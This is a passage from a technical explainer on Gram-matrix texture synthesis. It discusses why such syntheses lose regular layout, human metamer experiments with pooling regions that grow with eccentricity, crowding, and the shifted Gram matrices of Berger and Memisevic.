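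Every square is still within about an eighth of its correct width, so any small part of the board looks acceptable. But the errors can accumulate across the board because the Gram loss doesn't compare the squares' positions to a common reference point. A tiler avoids this by measuring every tile from the same wall.

The small errors can remain because pooling layers make deeper activations less sensitive to shifts of a pixel or two, and because the search usually stops when the Gram matrices nearly match. A checkerboard with squares 7, 8 and 9 pixels wide can therefore come close to the averages of one whose squares are all 8 pixels wide.

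Wang, Xia and Zhang (2018), in *Texture Mixing by Interpolating Deep Statistics via Gaussian Models*, give a formula that makes the missing comparison explicit. Let $m_i$ be the mean of channel $i$, and treat the feature maps as if they wrapped round at the edges. The covariance between channel $i$ at one position and channel $j$ at a distance $s$ from it is

$$C_{ij}(s)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_k \left(F_{i,k}-m_i\right)\left(F_{j,k+s}-m_j\right).$$

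The Gram matrix contains only the part with no shift:

$$G_{ij}=C_{ij}(0)+m_i m_j .$$

On a perfect checkerboard, a shift of two or twenty squares brings the pattern back onto itself, so $C_{ij}(s)$ equals $C_{ij}(0)$ at both distances. On the drifting board, the covariance is still high after two squares but falls as the distance grows. The two boards therefore differ mainly at large $s$, where the Gram matrix has no entries.

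Large receptive fields could in principle make up for this. The field at pool4 is 124 pixels wide, enough for about fifteen of these squares, so a single activation could depend on the length of a whole run. But to prevent drift, some channel would have to respond differently to runs of 120 and 124 pixels, and object recognition does not obviously require such precision. Liu and Gousseau also tried 7 × 7 filters from another network, and additional layers, but neither solved the problem.

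The spacing in a row of windows can be reproduced incorrectly even when no errors accumulate. If the blank wall between two windows is wider than the receptive fields in use, the statistics don't constrain the distance between the windows, just as they don't constrain the distance between the cup and the book on the grey background.

A third kind of fault probably arises because synthesis starts from noise and corrects each position separately, so a pattern can form in many places at once. Two patches of checkerboard may each be perfect but one square out of step, which leaves a seam where they meet.

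Such a seam adds very little to the loss, although people notice it immediately. On the board of 32 × 32 squares, a seam one square wide covers one thirty-second of the image. If a feature is absent from the seam and normal everywhere else, its mean square falls by about 3%. The loss squares this difference, so the feature's mean square contributes only about a thousandth of what it would if the feature were missing from the whole image. Moving the seam one column to the side leaves the loss about the same, so the gradient does not push it towards the edge, where it would disappear.

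Gravel avoids this failure because its stones do not form a grid. The positions of distant stones in the example are unrelated, so the covariance at long distances is close to zero and the new image has no long-range structure to reproduce. The same spacing errors occur, but a stone two pixels too far from its neighbour is within the normal variation of gravel. A boundary between two separately formed patches also looks like ordinary gravel.

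Methods that do not rely on averaged statistics need not have this weakness. Patch-based synthesis builds a new texture by copying pieces of the example, and Berger and Memisevic consider it better suited to near-regular textures because it can lay the pieces side by side like tiles. De Paolis and colleagues note that diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images in many small steps, have more recently come into practical use for textures. A diffusion model need not match a Gram matrix, so we cannot use the argument from averaging to predict whether it will keep a course of bricks straight, and would need to test it separately on regular textures.

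### A test with human observers

Most judgements of these failures come from researchers looking at their own results. In *A parametric texture model based on deep convolutional features closely matches texture appearance for humans*, Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2017) measured what other people notice. They chose twelve photographs with varied structure, some of them obviously periodic, converted them to greyscale and reduced them to 256 × 256 pixels.

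For each photograph, the Portilla–Simoncelli model and five Gram models each synthesised ten new images. The simplest Gram model used only conv1_1. The others added conv2_1, conv3_1, conv4_1 and conv5_1 in turn.

On each trial, an observer saw three different patches of 128 × 128 pixels arranged around the centre of the screen. Two came from the original photograph and one from a synthesis, or the reverse. The observer had to pick the patch whose source differed from that of the other two. Since the odd patch was equally often real or synthetic, always choosing the most natural-looking patch would not work. Guessing gives one correct answer in three.

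The experiment had two viewing conditions. In the first, the patches appeared for 200 milliseconds while observers looked at the central point, so the patches fell just outside the centre of vision. In the second, the patches stayed visible for 2 seconds and observers could look at each in turn. Two of the authors completed 3,600 trials each, and ten people who did not know the study's purpose completed 720 each.

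When observers saw the textures briefly in peripheral vision, they could not tell the Gram versions from the originals for 10 of the 12 textures. The Portilla–Simoncelli model did slightly better, with 11, although it matches only about 1,000 numbers, while the two largest Gram models match about 175,000 and 306,000. When observers could inspect the images freely, the Gram models did better, succeeding on nine textures while the Portilla–Simoncelli model succeeded on four. Averaged over the models, the odds of a correct answer were about 3.4 times higher under free inspection than in brief peripheral viewing.

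In a second experiment, five observers did the same task with a model that matches both the power spectrum and the Gram matrices. The results under free inspection fall into four groups.

| Textures | Portilla–Simoncelli | Gram matrices | Gram matrices and power spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet, cracks, gravel, paper | pass | pass | pass |
| Beans, bricks, flowers, grass, scrap | fail | pass | pass |
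| Metal floor, roof tiles | fail | fail | pass |
| Candy | fail | fail | fail |

The bricks, which are among the successes, are easy to make out in this photograph but are not arranged periodically. The obstacle is evidently regular layout rather than material, since the metal and roof tiles that fail are regularly arranged.

The roof tiles were also the only texture on which the Portilla–Simoncelli model beat the Gram models. This fits the explanation that the Gram models fail because they lack long-distance comparisons, since the Portilla–Simoncelli model includes autocorrelations over short distances.

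Adding the power spectrum lowered observers' accuracy on the metal floor and the roof tiles to roughly chance, although one of the authors could still pick out the metal reliably. It may also have slightly worsened the syntheses of beans, bricks, flowers and grass, which observers detected a little more accurately than the plain Gram versions. Liu and Gousseau, judging by eye, had reported that the spectrum constraint does no harm where the original method already works.

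Every model failed on the candy image, a photograph of large, glossy, overlapping sweets with shading that suggests depth. The image is not periodic, so drifting intervals do not explain the failure. Wallis and colleagues suspect that the sweets and their overlaps were too large for single filters at some critical layer, but changing the image size did not seem to help. The Gram syntheses kept the gloss, which the Portilla–Simoncelli versions lost.

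A model could pass this test by copying the photograph and shifting it sideways, because observers never saw the same piece twice. To check for copying, Wallis and colleagues compared pieces of each synthesis with the best-matching piece of the original, at widths of 32, 64 and 128 pixels. The syntheses were no more similar to the originals than different pieces of the originals were to each other. The metal and the roof tiles were the most self-similar at every width, so a successful synthesis of either must closely resemble the original.

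The nine passes probably overstate how well the Gram matrix preserves layout. Each patch was only half as wide as the synthesised image, so an error visible only over 200 pixels could not affect anyone's answer. Each combination of texture, model and viewing condition in the first experiment had 100 trials, too few to reliably distinguish an accuracy of 40% from guessing. The twelve photographs were also hand-picked, so the nine passes do not estimate how often the method succeeds on textures in general.

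Observers can score poorly even when a synthesis looks visibly different from the original. Under inspection, they easily spotted a single synthetic patch of candy or roof tiles shown with two real ones, but did relatively poorly when the real patch was the odd one out. Wallis and colleagues suggest that syntheses of these textures differ from each other as well as from the original, so when two syntheses appear with a real patch, all three look different and an observer may choose the wrong one.

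Passing the test is also a weaker requirement than being a metamer, because observers could probably see that the three patches were different images. They could not tell which one came from a different source, so the synthesis passed as another sample of the same material.

### The statistic or the optimiser

The crooked wall could be the fault of the optimiser rather than the Gram matrix. The example itself has a loss of zero, so whenever synthesis stops above zero, the optimiser has missed at least one image with a lower loss. If the optimiser is at fault, the matrices might describe the wall well enough, and a better optimiser would straighten the courses.

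Comparing the final losses of two optimiser runs can separate the two explanations. Both runs would target the same brick wall with the same layers and weights. The first would start from noise, and the second from a photograph of another stretch of the wall, which already has straight courses but different bricks. Suppose the first run ends with crooked courses and the second with straight ones. If the final losses are about equal, the Gram matrices do not distinguish the two layouts, and the failure comes from the statistic. If the straight wall ends with a much lower loss, the information was in the matrices and the first run got stuck.

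A single final loss is hard to interpret because its size depends on the image, the weights and the number of entries. A seam through a checkerboard also adds so little to the loss that it can be low even when the search is partly responsible for the wrong layout.

Wallis and colleagues published losses for ten syntheses of their brick texture. With conv1_1 alone, the loss fell almost to zero and the search stopped early. With three or more layers, the loss levelled off above zero after about 750 of the 1,000 steps. They interpret this as a local minimum, where every small change increases the loss. The final loss rose faster than the number of statistics.

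They attribute this to the largest models having more statistics than the image has pixels. That can make the search harder, but a loss of zero is still possible because the original photograph satisfies every statistic.

The search therefore falls short of a perfect match. But the losses are for the irregular bricks, which observers could not tell from the original, so a loss above zero need not produce a visible fault. Wallis and colleagues also report that the coarse structure was largely fixed within 200 steps and that later steps mostly removed fine noise, so running the same search for longer is unlikely to straighten a wall. Both explanations fit this result, because the coarse structure would stop changing if the loss did not depend on it or if the search were trapped.

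They wanted to test whether syntheses with higher losses were easier to detect, but could not because they had not saved the losses from before a final step that adjusted each image's brightness values. That step substantially changed the losses and even their ranking.

Adding the power spectrum repaired the layout of the metal and roof-tile textures, but this does not conclusively show that the Gram statistic lacks the layout information. The extra term also changes the gradient at every step, and because it depends on the whole image, it may align separate patches where the Gram loss alone would leave them stuck. The comparison was also not perfectly controlled, since the spectrum model used different code, a different selection of layers and up to 2,000 steps instead of 1,000. Wallis and colleagues argue, however, that the spectrum itself was the most important change.

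The ring layouts prove that the statistic alone can cause such a failure, but it is still uncertain how much of the disorder in a particular brick wall comes from the search. The best available check, a 2019 follow-up summarised by Funke (2023) in *Visual Processing and Latent Representations in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, used other images. Observers compared photographs with syntheses that matched statistics within many small regions. They detected the syntheses more easily for scenes than for textures, and in a control analysis, the final loss alone could not explain the difference.

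## Failures on objects and scenes, and pooling over smaller regions

Photographs of objects and scenes lose even more in Gram synthesis than brick walls do. Gatys and colleagues showed this by running their procedure on a photograph from ImageNet, the labelled image collection used to train VGG-19. The result was a texturised version of the photograph in which small pieces looked right but were no longer in their original places.

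The intact pieces grew as Gatys and colleagues matched more layers, which they attribute to larger receptive fields. Even at pool4, a single activation depends on an area at most 124 pixels wide, and mostly on a smaller part of it.

### Why layout is harder than regularity

On a brick wall, the relation between one brick and the next occurs hundreds of times, so a statistic that compares positions one brick apart averages many examples of the same relation and describes all of them well. In a photograph of a street, a particular door lies below a particular window only once. An average over the whole picture mixes that relation with those between all other pairs of places the same distance apart, most of which contain neither a door nor a window.

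The underlying difficulty is that a scene is not stationary. Suppose the top half of a photograph shows sky and the bottom half shows grass. Ignoring the few positions along the horizon, its Gram matrix is

$$G = \tfrac12\,G_{\text{sky}} + \tfrac12\,G_{\text{grass}}.$$

This matrix describes a mixture of sky and grass that appears in neither half of the photograph. A new image can match it closely with large patches of sky and grass in any arrangement, including grass above sky.

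People also judge synthesized scenes more strictly than textures, because a street with its doors and windows rearranged is no longer the same street, whereas gravel with its stones moved is still the same gravel. Experiments with scenes therefore usually test whether observers can distinguish the synthesized image from the original photograph.

Some information about a scene survives without its layout. In *The role of scene summary statistics in object recognition*, Lauer, Cornelissen and colleagues (2018) made Portilla–Simoncelli textures from photographs of eight kinds of place, including kitchens, offices, forests and beaches. People told indoor from outdoor places more accurately with these textures than with control images that kept the colours but not the higher-order statistics. The textures gave no significant advantage when people had to name the kind of place. People could probably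 identify many of the forests and beaches from the colours alone.

### Averaging within regions

One remedy is to average over many smaller regions instead of the whole image. Let $w_r(k)$ be the weight of position $k$ in region $r$, with the weights in each region adding up to one. Each region then has its own Gram matrix,

$$G^{(r)} = \sum_k w_r(k)\, f_k f_k^\top .$$

A single region with equal weights gives the ordinary Gram matrix. If every region contains only one position, each matrix is $f_k f_k^\top$. For VGG-19's non-negative activations, this determines the feature vector at that position, so the statistics together determine the entire feature map. Between these extremes, region size controls how far a feature can move without changing the statistics.

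The earlier ring of eight positions shows the effect. Layout P alternates between features A and B, and the table gives the number of layouts with the same statistics as P. Every position in a region has equal weight.

| Regions | Layouts with the same statistics as P |
|---|---|
| All eight positions together | 70 |
| Positions 1–4 and 5–8 | 36 |
| Positions 1–4, 3–6, 5–8 and 7–2 | 18 |
| Each position separately | 1 |

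Layout Q, with all its A's on one side, no longer matches P once there are two regions, because positions 1–4 contain four A's in Q but only two in P. Overlapping the regions halves the number of matching layouts again without making the regions smaller, because each position now counts toward two averages. However, 11001100 still has the same statistics as P. Regions limit how far the parts of an image can move, but only overlapping regions and receptive fields constrain the order within each region.

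Pooling over smaller regions ties features to places in the frame, as spatial tags do, but nobody has to supply a period or draw a mask. However, it makes synthesis less able to produce anything new. With small enough regions, any statistic of this kind will reproduce any photograph, so a successful match means little unless one knows the region size.

### Regions that grow with distance from the gaze

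In 2011, Jeremy Freeman and Eero Simoncelli based the sizes of the regions on human vision. People see fine detail only near the point they are looking at. Further out, each neuron in the brain's visual areas responds to a larger part of the scene. They therefore averaged texture statistics, similar to those of the Portilla–Simoncelli model, within smoothly overlapping regions that grow in proportion to their distance from the point of gaze. This distance, called eccentricity, is measured in degrees of visual angle, and a thumb at arm's length is about two degrees wide.

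The scale factor of such a model is the diameter of a region divided by its eccentricity:

$$s = \frac{\text{diameter of the region}}{\text{distance from the point of gaze}} .$$

At a scale factor of 0.5, a region centred 10 degrees from the gaze is 5 degrees across. Synthesis starts from noise and produces an image that matches the photograph closely at the centre and becomes more jumbled towards the edges. A viewer who looks steadily at the centre may not notice the jumbling, though it is obvious to anyone who looks straight at it.

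The critical scale is the largest scale factor at which observers cannot tell the images apart. For a photograph $I$ and a synthesis $\hat I_s$ made at scale $s$,

$$s_{\text{crit}}(I) = \max\{\,s : \hat I_s \text{ and } I \text{ are indistinguishable}\,\}.$$

If the visual system averages these statistics over fixed regions, syntheses at the system's own scale must be metamers for every photograph. The system's scale therefore cannot be larger than the lowest critical scale measured for any photograph, however well the model does on other images.

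Freeman and Simoncelli estimated a critical scale of about 0.5. This matched the rate at which receptive fields grow with eccentricity in V2, the second visual area of the cortex. Receptive fields in V1, the first visual area, are only about half as large at the same eccentricity. The estimate also agreed with Bouma's law, a rule of thumb that an object in peripheral vision becomes hard to recognise when other things are closer to it than about half its eccentricity, an effect called crowding. Other researchers later treated the result as evidence that people experience the edges of their visual field as a kind of texture.

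### A test against the original photographs

The estimate of 0.5 came from experiments in which observers compared two syntheses of the same photograph but never saw the photograph itself. Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019), in *Image content is more important than Bouma’s Law for scene metamers*, point out that two syntheses can look the same for trivial reasons. For example, two samples of white noise with the brightness and contrast of a street photograph are hard to tell apart, but both are easy to distinguish from the photograph.

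They repeated the test with original photographs included, using ten scene-like and ten texture-like greyscale images. The scene-like images had long edges, borders between objects, faces, text or buildings, and the texture-like images had large areas of material such as grass, leaves, gravel or fur. Eight observers looked at a central point while three images appeared in turn for 200 milliseconds each, one second apart. Two images were identical and the observer had to pick the odd one out, so a guess had a one in three chance of being right. An eye tracker ended the trial if the observer looked away from the centre.

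At a scale factor of 0.5, every observer could distinguish the photographs from the syntheses. The estimated critical scales, with 95% credible intervals in brackets, were as follows.

| Images compared | Scene-like | Texture-like |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph and synthesis | 0.22 (0.18–0.27) | 0.36 (0.29–0.43) |
| Two syntheses | 0.28 (0.21–0.36) | 0.37 (0.27–0.50) |

Reducing the scale factor from 0.5 to 0.22 requires about five times as many regions and statistics, because the number of regions needed to cover an image is inversely proportional to the square of the scale factor. The critical scale for scenes is close to the receptive-field scaling of V1, so the experiment removes the apparent match with V2.

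The figure of 0.22 is an extrapolation. A synthesis at a scale factor of 0.25 took about 35 hours, and the software could not reliably produce smaller ones. Wallis and colleagues obtained the critical scale $s_c$ by fitting a formula from the 2011 study to the observers' sensitivity,

$$d'(s) = \alpha\left(1-\frac{s_c^2}{s^2}\right) \quad\text{for } s > s_c,$$

with a sensitivity of zero at smaller scales. The constant $\alpha$ is the sensitivity that observers approach when the regions are very large. With $s_c = 0.22$, sensitivity at a scale of 0.25 is still about 23% of this maximum, and the formula estimates where it would reach zero. For two of the photographs, the estimate was about 0.14. Observers distinguished both of them easily even at 0.25, so the true values may be lower still.

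According to Funke's summary, a control analysis in this study counted against the optimiser as the explanation. When Wallis and colleagues removed the four scene-like images with the highest final losses, the two groups had about equal average losses, but the critical scales were still 0.24 and 0.36.

The choice of photographs is a more serious concern, because it drew on a pilot experiment that had shown which images were easy to discriminate, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to photographs in general. But this selection does not justify keeping the estimate of 0.5, because a theory of fixed regions has to work for every image, including those chosen because they were difficult for the theory.

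### Network features and local distortions

The first model may have failed because its wavelet statistics were too weak to describe a scene, not because it averaged them. To test this, Wallis and colleagues built a second model with features from VGG-19. They divided the image into 32 sectors and 28 rings around the point of gaze, leaving out the centre. Within each region, they matched the mean of every channel in five layers, from conv1_1 to conv5_1. They did this at three image sizes to capture longer-range structure.

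The network version failed in much the same way. Observers could still distinguish its syntheses from photographs, more easily when the photographs were scene-like than when they were texture-like. The model used channel means rather than full Gram matrices, so the result does not rule out that a richer statistic of the same features could succeed. Wallis and colleagues accept that some unknown set of statistics might still produce metamers at the scale of V2.

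*Towards Metamerism via Foveated Style Transfer* (Deza, Jonnalagadda and Eckstein, 2017) had reported similar figures for another model that used VGG-19. For each region, the model blends the photograph's features with noise that has the same channel means and standard deviations, and a decoder network turns the blend into an image. Three observers compared images made from ten photographs. The critical scale was 0.51 when they compared two syntheses and about 0.25 when they compared a synthesis with its reference image.

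This agreement is weaker support than it seems. Deza and colleagues chose the amount of noise in each region so that the visible distortion would match that of the Freeman–Simoncelli model, which makes similar critical scales more likely. They also used the decoder's reconstruction of the photograph as the reference, because the decoder could not reproduce the photograph exactly.

In another experiment, Wallis and colleagues tested the Gram matrix more directly. They replaced a small circular patch of a photograph, centred about 6 degrees from the point of gaze, with a texture synthesised from the Gram matrices of the same area. They then blended the patch's edges into the surroundings. The experiment used 389 photographs that they had not selected for difficulty. The patch fell on a scene-like area in 229 of them and on a texture-like area in 160. Four observers saw the original and distorted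 versions one after the other and had to say which was distorted.

In texture-like areas, observers did little better than guessing even when the patch had a radius of nearly 5 degrees and almost reached the point of gaze. In scene-like areas, they readily detected patches with a radius of 3.4 degrees or more. The largest patches were about 10 degrees across at an eccentricity of 6 degrees, equivalent to a scale factor of about 1.6. So the Gram matrix can adequately represent a very large region of texture, but even much smaller regions are too large for other content.

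The difference holds within a single picture. Wallis and colleagues distorted two places in a photograph of a street, a sign in the upper left and some brickwork at the point of gaze. The distorted sign is easy to notice because its lettering breaks up, but many viewers will miss the distorted bricks even while looking straight at them.

A likely reason is that fixed regions repeat the problem of the sky and the grass on a smaller scale. If a region straddles the edge of a roof, its statistics average roof and sky and describe neither. Smaller regions help, but they also preserve fine detail in the grass elsewhere in the picture, where a much coarser summary would have looked the same. Wallis and colleagues suggest that an efficient model would adapt its regions or features to the content, perhaps by first dividing the image into surfaces and objects.

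They found some support for this in the corners and junctions of the 20 photographs. Where the edge of one object disappears behind another, the outlines form a T, which helps people see which surface is in front. Photographs with more T-junctions tended to have lower critical scales (correlation −0.54), as did those with more L-shaped corners (−0.63). Wallis and colleagues regard this pattern as a hypothesis for a further experiment, because they looked for it only after seeing their results and because pictures with many junctions also have many edges of every kind.

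### What a failed match can refute

Simoncelli returned to the question with other colleagues in *Foveated metamers of the early visual system* (Broderick, Rufo and colleagues, October 2026). They argue that experimenters should distinguish the scale at which images become indistinguishable from how easily people tell them apart at larger scales. A pooling model predicts that two images with equal statistics at the right scale will look the same, but it doesn't predict how different they will look when the regions are too large. It therefore does not count against the model if observers notice the difference more often for a street than for a lawn at those larger scales.

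They compare this with colour-matching experiments. These establish which mixtures of light look identical, and they led to the theory that the eye has three kinds of colour receptor. The experiments do not show whether blue looks more like green or red, but nobody takes that as a failure of the theory.

Their own experiments used simpler statistics. One model averaged only brightness within each region, and the other also averaged the strength of waves at four orientations and six scales, but not their phases. Eight observers viewed large images, about 54 by 42 degrees, based on 20 photographs. When the observers compared syntheses with the originals, the critical scale was about 0.016 for the brightness model and 0.06 for the model that included wave strength.

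Within each model, the critical scale varied little between photographs, unlike in the results of Wallis and colleagues. At larger scales, however, some photographs were easier to discriminate than others. With the wave-strength model, observers scored only slightly above chance on a picture of a llama even when the regions were very large, while a picture of New York was the easiest to distinguish. Much of the llama picture is cloud-like, whereas the buildings in the New York picture have sharp edges that depend on phase alignment.

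The argument is sound for large regions, but it does not remove the main objection to the 2011 estimate. Wallis and colleagues reported a difference in the critical scale itself, and the new experiments did not test the texture statistics they had used. All photographs may share one low critical scale, with the distortions in grass and gravel too faint to detect until the regions are larger. That shared scale would still have to be the low value for scenes, not 0.5.

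The 2026 experiments give a further reason to distrust comparisons between two syntheses. With the wave-strength model, the critical scale for these comparisons was about 0.25 when both syntheses started from white noise. It fell to about 0.11 when they started from other photographs, because traces of those photographs made the syntheses easier to tell apart. When a synthesis was compared with the original, the critical scale was about 0.07 with either kind of start. Only one observer, an author of the study, completed the tests that started from photographs, but the effect was large.

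Syntheses that start from noise are evidently a narrow sample of the images with the required statistics, and they resemble each other more than they resemble the photograph. The same may be true of Gram syntheses, which usually start from noise too.

Broderick and colleagues also counted the statistics their models keep. The wave-strength model has about 35% as many statistics as the image has pixels at the critical scale for comparing a synthesized image with the original, and 2.6% at the scale for comparing two images synthesized from noise. Both percentages overstate the information, because the regions overlap and many of the statistics are redundant. Even so, a pooled description that preserves the look of a scene compresses the image much less than the earlier estimates suggested.

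### Small line offsets and crowding

Pooled statistics can also lose arrangement at a much finer scale. A vernier is a pair of vertical lines, one above the other, with a slight sideways offset. Vision scientists use it to measure crowding by asking whether the lower line is to the left or the right. The task is easy when the vernier appears alone. Drawing a square around the vernier makes the task much harder, but adding a row of more squares on both sides makes it easier again, an effect known as uncrowding.

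Doerig, Bornet and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Bouma's window*, tested a range of vision models on such figures. For the Gatys procedure, they synthesised 100 textures from verniers with and without surrounding shapes. Five people who knew how the textures were made then guessed from them whether each original vernier was offset to the left or right. They scored at chance on every figure, including the vernier on its own. Changing the size of the figures did not improve their scores.

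This failure differs from the loss of layout in the ImageNet photograph. The two lines are close enough together for a single activation to encode their offset, so the offset can survive averaging. Doerig and colleagues trained a classifier on single layers of AlexNet, an older object-recognition network, and it identified the offset of an isolated vernier with 100% accuracy in most of the convolutional layers. The comparison is imperfect, because the textures came from VGG-19 and the classifier had 250,000 training examples, but it shows that convolutional features can preserve an offset that people cannot see in the synthesised images.

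Doerig and colleagues note that the Gatys procedure was not designed for line drawings. An isolated vernier on a blank background is very unlike a stationary texture, so the result is better evidence of the statistic's limits than of its performance on textures such as gravel.

Averaging within regions works better here, though not for every effect. Doerig and colleagues also tried the Texture Tiling Model, which computes Portilla–Simoncelli statistics in overlapping regions that grow with eccentricity. It reproduced crowding, since a nearby square falls into the same regions as the vernier and the two become jumbled. In people, squares as far as 8.5 degrees away can make the vernier clearer, but the model did not reproduce this uncrowding because distant squares share no region with the vernier. Doerig and colleagues judged the images themselves, on a selection of the figures, but the explanation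 does not depend on fine judgements.

Only one model, a version of LAMINART, produced uncrowding consistently. This network links aligned shapes by illusory contours and then separates the resulting groups. Once the squares form their own group, they no longer interfere with the vernier. This fits Wallis and colleagues' suggestion that pooling regions should follow the content of the image. The model still failed on some figures with irregular shapes or stars.

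Rosenholtz, Yu and Keshvari (2019) defend the pooling account in *Challenges to pooling models of crowding*. Ruth Rosenholtz also co-wrote the paper by Doerig and colleagues, so the two papers do not represent separate camps. Rosenholtz and colleagues argue that researchers tend to picture a model that averages one or two features, such as the tilt of a line, whereas a realistic model pools around a thousand and retains far more information. They add that surrounding shapes may act as cues that help people locate the target, which would improve their answers without changing what peripheral vision encodes. They conclude that pooling remains a viable account of the information lost in crowding, but acknowledge that many of the challenges still need quantitative tests.

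In *High-Level Effects in Crowding Cannot Be Explained by High-Dimensional Pooling*, Manassi (2022) ran the Texture Tiling Model on figures from six studies of grouping and face perception and found that it explained none of the effects. The report is a short conference abstract, so it is hard to tell how much the result depends on how he judged the model's output. For now, the evidence favours the view that people use relations between distant parts of an image that pooling over fixed regions discards.

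Some recent work on scenes does not use averaged statistics. Raina, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *Generating metamers of human scene understanding*, generate images with a diffusion model guided by features from DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels. The features come from a 32 × 32 grid of patches. A blurred copy of the photograph supplies features for the whole scene, and the sharp original supplies them only for the places a viewer looked at. A learned network compresses each set before passing it to the diffusion model, but unlike a Gram matrix, this network need not treat all positions alike.

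In the experiment, people looked at a photograph, waited five seconds while the model generated a new version, and then saw either that version or the original for 200 milliseconds. They often judged the generated version to be the same as the photograph. This test is easier to pass than Wallis and colleagues' test because viewers had to compare a brief glimpse with a memory several seconds old. It measures what people remember of a scene, including its rough layout, so a generated image can pass even if many of its details are wrong.

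## Correlating feature maps with shifted copies

Averaging within small regions preserves layout by tying features to places in the frame, so a new sample of the texture can vary less. In 2016, Berger and Memisevic proposed constraining the distances between features while leaving their absolute positions free. They multiply each activation by activations a set distance away, as well as by those at the same position, and average the products over the whole image.

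### The shifted Gram matrix

For a horizontal shift of $\delta$ positions, Berger and Memisevic take two copies of a layer's feature maps. They remove the last $\delta$ columns from the first copy and the first $\delta$ columns from the second. The cropped copies have the same size, and each position in the first now lines up with the position $\delta$ columns to its right in the second. Multiplying the copies position by position and averaging gives one number for each pair of channels. If $F_i(r,c)$ is the activation of channel $i$ in row $r$ and column $c$, and the map has $W$ columns and $M$ positions, the result is

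$$G^{x,\delta}_{ij}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{r}\sum_{c=1}^{W-\delta}F_i(r,c)\,F_j(r,c+\delta).$$

For a vertical shift they crop rows instead, which gives $G^{y,\delta}$. A shift of zero gives the ordinary Gram matrix.

The two channels used earlier to compute a Gram matrix by hand were 2 0 1 1 and 1 0 3 0. For a shift of 1, cropping leaves 2 0 1 from channel 1 and 0 3 0 from channel 2, so $G_{12}=0$. In the opposite order, cropping leaves 1 0 3 from channel 2 and 0 1 1 from channel 1, so $G_{21}=3/4=0.75$. Channel 1 is therefore sometimes active just to the right of channel 2, but never just to its left. The ordinary matrix is symmetric, so it cannot represent this difference. A shifted matrix for $N$ channels has $N^2$ distinct entries, nearly twice as many as the ordinary one.

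The extra loss for one layer and one shift is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\delta}=\tfrac12\left(\big\|\hat G^{x,\delta}-G^{x,\delta}\big\|^2+\big\|\hat G^{y,\delta}-G^{y,\delta}\big\|^2\right),$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Berger and Memisevic add these terms, weighted by layer, to the ordinary Gram loss and run the same search from noise.

Berger and Memisevic relate their matrices to grey-level co-occurrence matrices, which Robert Haralick and colleagues introduced in 1973. A co-occurrence matrix counts how often a pixel of one shade lies at a given offset from a pixel of another, so it contains the second-order statistics of Julesz's conjecture. If each shade had its own channel, with an activation of 1 where a pixel has that shade and 0 elsewhere, the shifted Gram matrix would be this table of counts divided by the number of positions. Berger and Memisevic use features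 from VGG-19 instead of shades, and they omit the two diagonal directions that co-occurrence matrices usually include.

### The ring layouts again

Shifts wrap around the ring of eight positions, so nothing is cropped. With a shift of 1, the average of AA differs between layouts P and Q, as shown earlier. The average of AB also differs. It is 0.5 for P, because every A has a B to its right, and 0.125 for Q.

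The next table gives the average of AA at three shifts and includes two other rings from earlier. Every position holds either A or B, and A fills half of them, so AB is always 0.5 minus AA.

| Layout | Shift 1 | Shift 2 | Shift 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: 10101010 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Q: 11110000 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 11001100 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11101000 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Whether two rings can be separated depends on the shifts used. The last two rings contain the same neighbouring pairs, so shift 1 does not separate them, but shift 2 does. Shift 4 alone would not separate P from 11001100, because both repeat after four positions.

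The new terms also change how the search corrects the image. Let $D=\hat G^{x,\delta}-G^{x,\delta}$ be the mismatch for one horizontal shift, and write $k+\delta$ and $k-\delta$ for the positions $\delta$ columns to the right and left of $k$. Away from the borders, the gradient of $\|D\|^2$ is

$$\frac{\partial \|D\|^2}{\partial \hat f_k}=\frac{2}{M}\left(D\,\hat f_{k+\delta}+D^\top \hat f_{k-\delta}\right).$$

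Correlating feature maps with shifted copies makes the correction at a position depend on the features to either side, so the location of one window can affect the correction to another. With the ordinary Gram loss, the correction depends only on the features at that position.

When a search for P reaches Q, the ordinary Gram loss provides no correction. Adding shift 1 produces a mismatch of 0.375 for AA and BB and −0.375 for AB and BA. At positions 2 and 3 of Q, where both neighbours are A, the correction weakens A and strengthens B. At positions 6 and 7, it weakens B and strengthens A. Both changes break up the long runs.

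### Brick walls and the choice of shifts

Berger and Memisevic tested different shifts on a brick wall, using only layer pool2. Neighbouring positions in this layer are 4 image pixels apart, so shifts of 4, 8, 16 and 32 positions correspond to 16, 32, 64 and 128 pixels. Used alone, shifts of 4 and 8 positions worked well, while shifts of 16 and 32 did not help. They explain that a brick depends mostly on its immediate neighbours, which the longer shifts skip.

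The ring suggests another reason. The correlation at a long shift can show that a pattern repeats after a certain distance, but not what lies in between, just as the correlation at shift 4 is consistent with both P and 11001100.

This result is consistent with the earlier argument that accumulated errors are most visible at long distances, because a long shift can correct drift only if the example is regular over that distance, and real brick walls vary. Short shifts should make each spacing error smaller, though the errors can still add up. Longer shifts might be more useful on a perfect checkerboard, and Berger and Memisevic accept that shifts of 16 or 32 could suit images with longer structures.

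They then combined several shifts. Using 2, 4 and 8 together improved the wall, and adding 16 and 32 made no visible difference. The best shifts depend on both the layer and the texture, and finding them for every new image would be tedious. Since the extra shifts did no visible harm, they recommend a fixed, wide set for images of about 384 × 384 pixels.

| Layer | Channels | Shifts in positions | Shifts in image pixels | Numbers added |
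|---|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 64 | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | 4 to 128 | 49,152 |
| pool2 | 128 | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | 8 to 128 | 163,840 |
| pool3 | 256 | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 16 to 128 | 524,288 |
| pool4 | 512 | 2, 4, 8 | 32 to 128 | 1,572,864 |

The longest shift in every layer covers a third of the image's width. The layer conv1_1 has no shifted matrix because it has so many positions that the products require a lot of computation.

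The set adds 36 matrices to the five in the ordinary loss, but synthesis took only about 80% longer. Most of the time probably goes into passing the image through the network, which happens once per step however many shifts are used.

With these settings, the synthesized regular textures were visibly more orderly than those from the Gatys procedure, and some also reproduced the example's impression of depth. The extra terms did not improve the synthesis of an unstructured texture or visibly harm it. Berger and Memisevic judged these results by eye, and they claim only to narrow the gap to methods that copy patches.

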